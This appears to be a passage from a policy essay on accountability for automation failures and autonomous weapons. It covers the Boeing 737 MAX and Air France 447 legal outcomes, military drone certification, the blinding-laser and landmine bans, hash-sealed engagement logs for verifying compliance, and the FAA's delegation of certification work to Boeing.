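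In 2021 the Justice Department criminally charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors never charged the company with killing anyone. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a penalty and compensation, including $500 million for the victims' families, and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

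Prosecutors tried only one person over the 737 MAX crashes, Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about important changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of fraud after less than two hours of deliberation, though the verdict does not prove that his account was true. He resembles the operator in Elish's theory, because Boeing and the prosecutors blamed him for a failure that many other people had helped to cause.

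In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had violated its agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department then negotiated a new agreement without a guilty plea and asked him to dismiss the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would leave the company with no further punishment.

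Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that Boeing agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. With the 2021 fund, the payments to families came to about $2.7 million for each of the 346 victims, not counting private settlements and jury awards. O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse.

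A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called an earlier challenge premature and then ruled that the families were too late. He is arguing for his clients, but the frustration is understandable, because O'Connor found in 2022 that prosecutors had violated the families' rights by not consulting them about the first agreement, and they received no remedy. More than 60 other families supported the final deal, according to Boeing's lawyer. In May the appeals court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The case ended without a conviction of Boeing or any of its employees.

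### Manslaughter in the French courts

French prosecutors can charge a company with manslaughter, so the trial over Air France 447 dealt directly with the deaths. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding negligence but no certain causal link to the crash (Estado de Minas, *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio*, 2025). The companies could still be liable for compensation (Bir, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, 2026).

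Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but on appeal they argued that Airbus had underestimated the danger of failing airspeed probes and given airlines too little information, and that Air France had not trained its crews properly for such a failure. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that included the pilots' actions.

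Elish had used this crash as an example of how pilots become a moral crumple zone, and the appeal court similarly looked beyond the pilots when assigning responsibility. The word "solely" may go too far, though, because the official investigation listed the crew's actions among several causes. A court can reasonably hold companies responsible for failing to prepare pilots without deciding that the pilots made no mistakes.

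Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Together, the fines come to about €2,000 for each of the 228 people killed, which is trivial for companies of this size, though the conviction may damage their reputations. Both said they would appeal, and Airbus planned to take the case to France's highest court. There appears to have been no decision on a further appeal by early December, so the convictions are not final more than 17 years after the crash.

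In September 2026 another Paris court imposed the same maximum fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair for manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Investigators had found that ice-blocked sensors misled the aircraft's automatic throttle and that the crew did not respond in time. French judges seem increasingly willing to hold companies criminally responsible when a crew fails to manage automation, but two Paris cases do not show how courts elsewhere will rule.

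### Blame, punishment, compensation and explanation

People who demand accountability may want a judgment that a person or company did wrong, punishment, compensation, or an explanation of what happened. They may get one without the others. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, said there would be no meaningful accountability without a trial, according to Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died on Air France 447, was dissatisfied even after a conviction because he wanted the companies' executives to go to prison, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

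| | *Vincennes* | 737 MAX | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | The United States accepted no legal liability | Boeing admitted deception, but no court convicted it | An appeal court blamed both companies; not final |
| Punishment | None | Large fines for Boeing, none for any individual | Small fines for the companies; not final |
| Compensation | A payment eight years later | Settlements, victims' funds and jury awards | Available whether or not the convictions stand |
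| Explanation | The Navy investigated its own crew and published part of its report | Public reports from several investigations | A detailed public report from independent investigators |

Civil aviation is best at compensating for deaths and explaining them. Individuals are usually not punished, and blame may take many years to settle. This is partly deliberate, since Annex 13 keeps safety investigations separate from decisions about guilt so that people will admit their mistakes. That aim does not excuse managers who knowingly conceal a danger, or justify corporate fines so low that a large company would barely notice them.

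When an attack in war kills someone by mistake, there may be no blame, punishment, compensation or explanation. The lack of blame and punishment may be fair if everyone took proper care. But a family's financial loss is just as great after an honest mistake, and an army can often explain an error without accusing anyone of a crime. Explanation matters most because, without it, outsiders cannot tell an honest mistake from a reckless one.

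## What rules change in practice

Compensation and explanation come after someone has died. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope that rules will also change what armies build and use, but opponents doubt it. The history of military drones and earlier weapons bans provides some evidence about who is right.

### Permission to fly

Military authorities, rather than civil regulators, certify most military drones, and they usually belong to the defence ministry that buys the aircraft. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA5810 Issue 8* requires a new military air system to have a certificate before it enters service. Australia requires one for every aircraft on its defence register, although some new designs may make their first flights under a temporary permit, according to the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Chapter 5.3 Annex K*.

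NATO's *STANAG 4671* gives allied authorities a common code for fixed-wing drones that weigh between 150 kg and 20,000 kg and regularly share airspace with other aircraft. According to NATO, it grew out of a French proposal to adapt an existing standard for manned aircraft. If one member certifies that a drone complies, other members that have ratified the agreement should be able to approve its flights in their airspace more quickly.

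Much of the code resembles civil certification. Engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, and one operator has overall responsibility for safety, like the pilot in command of an airliner. The code allows higher failure rates because it derives from rules for small aircraft. In its first edition, an "extremely remote" failure happens between once in 100,000 and once in a million flight hours, compared with at most about once in 10 million for an airliner.

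The first edition does not cover how a drone carries and releases weapons, how well its radio link resists deliberate interference, or any flight in which the crew can't predict its actions. National authorities have to deal with these separately. A drone with a weapons mode can still get a certificate if that mode, while inactive, is sufficiently isolated from the rest of the system. An engineer would therefore check that a fault in the missile circuits can't disable the flight controls, but not whether the missile would hit a civilian vehicle.

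Airworthiness rules govern whether a drone may fly and don't address whom it may attack. Many of the weapons in dispute, such as the Kargu-2 at about 7 kg, are also too light for this code. NATO has a separate code for lighter drones, but it deals with airworthiness too.

### Euro Hawk and Protector

In January 2007 Germany ordered the development of Euro Hawk, a version of the American Global Hawk that would intercept radio and radar signals from high altitude. It was to replace crewed aircraft that stopped doing this work in 2010. The defence ministry decided on 10 May 2013 not to buy the production aircraft.

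By 19 December 2013 Germany had paid about €602.2 million for a drone and its listening equipment, according to a government reply to members of parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Nutzung des Spionagesystems ISIS und Subventionierung des Rüstungskonzerns EADS* (2014). About €312 million went to the aircraft and related American services, €287.7 million to developing and testing the listening equipment, and the rest to small support contracts. The prototype made its test flights in restricted and temporarily reserved airspace. Thirty-one soldiers completed their training to operate the drone, but it never entered service.

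*Umfassende Bestandsaufnahme und Risikoanalyse zentraler Rüstungsprojekte* (KPMG, P3 Group and TaylorWessing, 2014), an official review, found that certifying the Euro Hawk drone would have taken disproportionate effort. Germany had defined standards for certifying manned aircraft but still had none for unmanned ones. *Weitere Verwendung der HALE-Drohne Euro Hawk* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2014) also describes a dispute over whether the American certification papers for Global Hawk were good and complete enough for a German certificate. The government did not sue the contractor, partly because the contractor's own assets would probably not have covered the damages.

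Certification requirements stopped Euro Hawk, a military aircraft that the German government wanted and had largely paid to develop. The defence ministry cancelled it because nobody could produce enough evidence of its safety at a reasonable cost, not because tests had shown it to be dangerous. Authorities can also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Euro Hawk was based on Global Hawk, and NATO's version of Global Hawk later received an Italian military certificate and flies from Sicily.

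Germany responded by merging its scattered military certification offices into one authority, with about 400 planned posts. It then considered Triton, a drone from the same family as Euro Hawk. The Bundestag question *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr* states that the manufacturer had promised to hand over papers that the American government had kept secret for Euro Hawk. In 2020 Germany gave up on Triton as well, again over access to European airspace, and chose crewed business jets.

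The American company General Atomics designed Britain's Protector, which can carry missiles and bombs, to comply with the NATO code. Global Hawk, by contrast, first flew in 1998, years before NATO adopted the code. In July 2020 the British defence ministry announced a £65 million contract for the first three of 16 Protectors. That figure does not show how much of the price was due to certification.

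The ministry told Janes (2023) that the Protector drone could fly only in segregated airspace until it was certified, which the ministry hoped would happen in 2024. The Military Aviation Authority issued the certificate on 29 April 2025, allowing flights over populated areas, according to the manufacturer's account in ADS Group's *UK issues MTC for RAF's Protector RG Mk1* (2025). The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) reports that the drone first flew in Britain in November 2023, so it was limited to segregated airspace for about 17 months.

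The rule worked in both countries because the air force needed the authority's permission to fly in peacetime among airliners and over towns. An army doesn't need that permission to send a drone across a front line, so a rule on targeting would need some other means of enforcement, such as a legal reviewer who can stop a purchase.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use spreads. The ban, a protocol to the CCW, covers the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as a serious, irreversible loss of sight that glasses can't correct.

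Before the protocol on blinding lasers, China was marketing a portable laser that could injure eyes at long range. The US Army was working on a rifle-mounted laser that was meant for use against enemy optical equipment but could also have blinded people. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon in October 1995, the same month states adopted the protocol. No army is known to have made widespread use of blinding lasers since.

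This is good evidence that military powers will sometimes accept a ban early, even in a forum where any of them can block it, but weaker evidence that the ban caused the restraint. Armies may have given up a weapon they did not value much, since smoke and protective filters can defeat a laser, and a soldier close enough to blind an enemy could often shoot him instead.

The protocol was also narrow enough that states could keep laser rangefinders, target markers and devices that dazzle people temporarily, because none of these is designed to blind people permanently. By contrast, the definition of autonomous weapons that states adopted in September 2026 does not depend on design purpose, and it includes guns that navies have relied on for decades. A ban on a small class of autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, would resemble the laser ban more closely than a ban on everything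 in that definition would.

The protocol on blinding lasers has held even though it does not prohibit their manufacture. This may give supporters of a treaty some reason to worry less about the loss of the manufacturing rule from the Geneva text, but few armies had blinding lasers to stockpile, while many are buying drones that could become autonomous.

### What the landmine ban changed

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a harder test, because armies had used them for decades and owned millions of them. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

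Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the treaty is clearly responsible for much of that. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosives left in the ground fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, according to Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners. They rose again to about 6,300 in 2024, as wars spread in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The earlier fall is harder to attribute to the treaty, because clearance teams also worked outside it and several wars ended.

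Some states changed their behaviour without joining the mine ban treaty. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed. Once most countries had joined, foreign buyers became scarce, so manufacturers in countries outside the treaty had less reason to make mines for export. But this influence has limits, as the United States agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine, and Russia has laid them there on a huge scale.

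The withdrawals by five of Russia's neighbours took effect between 27 December 2025, when the Baltic states left, and 20 February 2026, when Poland did. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, which could not leave for that reason, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

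Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can reasonably take the withdrawals as evidence that states will abandon a ban when they feel threatened. The withdrawals are also evidence that the ban had constrained these governments, since they had little reason to leave a treaty they felt free to ignore. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise restrain many countries for 25 years and then lose the ones with a dangerous neighbour.

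Landmines differ from autonomous weapons in ways that made the landmine ban easier to apply. Inspectors can count mines and blow them up. Doctors can usually recognise the injuries mines cause, and pictures of people who had lost legs built much of the public support for the ban. Someone wounded by a drone can't tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so campaigners may find it harder to show what part autonomy played in an injury.

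### One drone, two modes

Suppose a drone's software finds vehicles in the camera image and draws a box around each one. The pilot selects a box and presses a button, and the drone attacks. A programmer could remove the instruction to wait for the button and let the software attack the vehicle with the highest score. The drone would then be autonomous, with the same camera, processor, radio and warhead as before.

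An inspector who examined the drone could not tell from the hardware which software version it would run in battle. Reading all the code would show only what was installed that day, and the army could change it after the visit. Inspectors can sometimes learn more from missing equipment. If a drone that hunts moving vehicles has no radio receiver or other control link, nobody can steer it, though finding a radio would not prove that anyone will use it.

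Other treaties had an easier task. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. The ICRC lists both treaties as successes, but the Soviet programme shows that states may break an unverified promise when a weapon seems valuable and cheating is easy to hide.

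### Logs, seals and inspectors

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking who controlled an attack instead of what a weapon could do. Armies would keep a tamper-evident record of each engagement that investigators could examine later. The table compares this idea with other ways to check compliance.

| Proposal | What it could show | How it could fail | Secrecy objection |
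|---|---|---|---|
| Log of each attack | The weapon's settings, and who approved what and when | The drone destroys its log on impact, or the army invents entries | An enemy could learn where units were and what the software recognises |
| Sealed records | Nobody changed the log afterwards | The log was false from the start, or the army never sealed it | The number of seals reveals how many attacks took place |
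| Inspection of testing | The tested version obeys its limits | The army later installs another version | Inspectors could learn the weapon's weaknesses |
| Reporting of incidents | Errors that recur across units or countries | Officers conceal mistakes or never learn of them | An enemy could learn which disguises work |

A sealed record relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The army keeps the log secret but immediately gives its hash to an outside body. If investigators later ask for the log, they recalculate its hash and compare it with the one the outside body holds. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered log would match is about one in 10⁷⁷. The army should also add a long random number to each log before calculating the hash, since an enemy might otherwise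 guess the contents of a short log and check the guess against the hash.

Investigators wouldn't have to open every log. Suppose an army sealed 10,000 logs and 1% of them showed attacks that broke the rules. If investigators opened 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of these would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

They could keep the other 9,700 closed, which partly answers the objection about secrecy. The calculation does not cover attacks that the army never recorded. To expose those, the army could seal a record of each munition, including its serial number, before launch. If investigators found wreckage whose serial number matched no sealed record, they would know a record was missing.

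Sealing the settings before launch also helps when a drone is lost. The attacks that most need checking are often those in which jamming has cut the link, so the drone can't send its log home before it explodes. If the army had already sealed the permitted area, running time and target profile, these settings would still show what the commander authorised, though not what the drone did.

A sealed log can still be false, because software could record an approval at 14:02 when no officer was there. Requiring approvals from a separate device that each officer carries would make this harder, but an army that controls all the devices could still fake approvals. Sealed records are therefore more useful to a government that wants to prove its compliance, or to a parliament checking its own army, than to a state trying to catch a rival determined to cheat.

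Inspectors could watch tests without seeing the source code. They might place vehicles inside and outside a permitted area and check that the weapon attacks only those inside. They could then record a hash of the tested software and compare it with hashes of the software in drones picked at random from storage. But an army that updates its software every week would need frequent visits, and it might refuse to let foreigners see how the weapon performs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, which could be a model for such tests.

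No outside authority now has these powers over autonomous weapons, and the EU AI Act exempts military systems. The group drafting an instrument in Geneva until 2028 could require sealed records without asking for code or training data, which Türkiye refuses to share. Incident reporting would probably be easier to start among allies, who already share some secrets and risk shooting down each other's aircraft.

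### When Boeing checked its own work

Aviation has inspectors, published standards and a regulator that can refuse to certify an aircraft. These did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, partly because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing.

Aviation regulators have long delegated some certification work because they cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers who worked for manufacturers but reported to the agency on certification. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed these engineers itself. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

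By late 2016 the FAA had delegated about nine-tenths of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, according to the US transportation department's inspector general. Meanwhile, Boeing had increased how far each MCAS activation could move the tail, from 0.6 degrees in the original version to 2.5 degrees at low speed in the final one. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand the change.

Delegation also put Boeing's authorised representatives in a difficult position, because they were supposed to represent the public while Boeing decided their pay and promotion. At least four of them knew how slowly a test pilot had responded to a simulated MCAS fault, and none told the FAA. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the engineers who answered an internal Boeing survey had felt undue pressure.

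Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the people who do delegated work and gives them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. For new and unusual features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the decision.

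The act has had mixed results. It would have stopped the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but Congress later exempted two more versions of the 737 MAX in return for other safety changes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's management of the factory and found the FAA's oversight ineffective. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's employees were still unsure how to report safety concerns and whether they could do so without retaliation.

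The FAA eventually used more effective powers. It kept the 737 MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months after the second crash, and it limited production after the panel blew out. It also took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX from Boeing, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them, but only in alternate weeks.

Armies depend on manufacturers too, because the engineers who trained a recognition system usually know most about where it fails. A contractor that tests its own weapon has much the same conflict of interest as Boeing did. But after two of Boeing's airliners crashed, several countries held public investigations, and foreign regulators grounded the plane before the FAA did. If a contractor concealed a fault in an autonomous weapon, secrecy could keep the evidence from everyone except the contractor and the army that approved the weapon.
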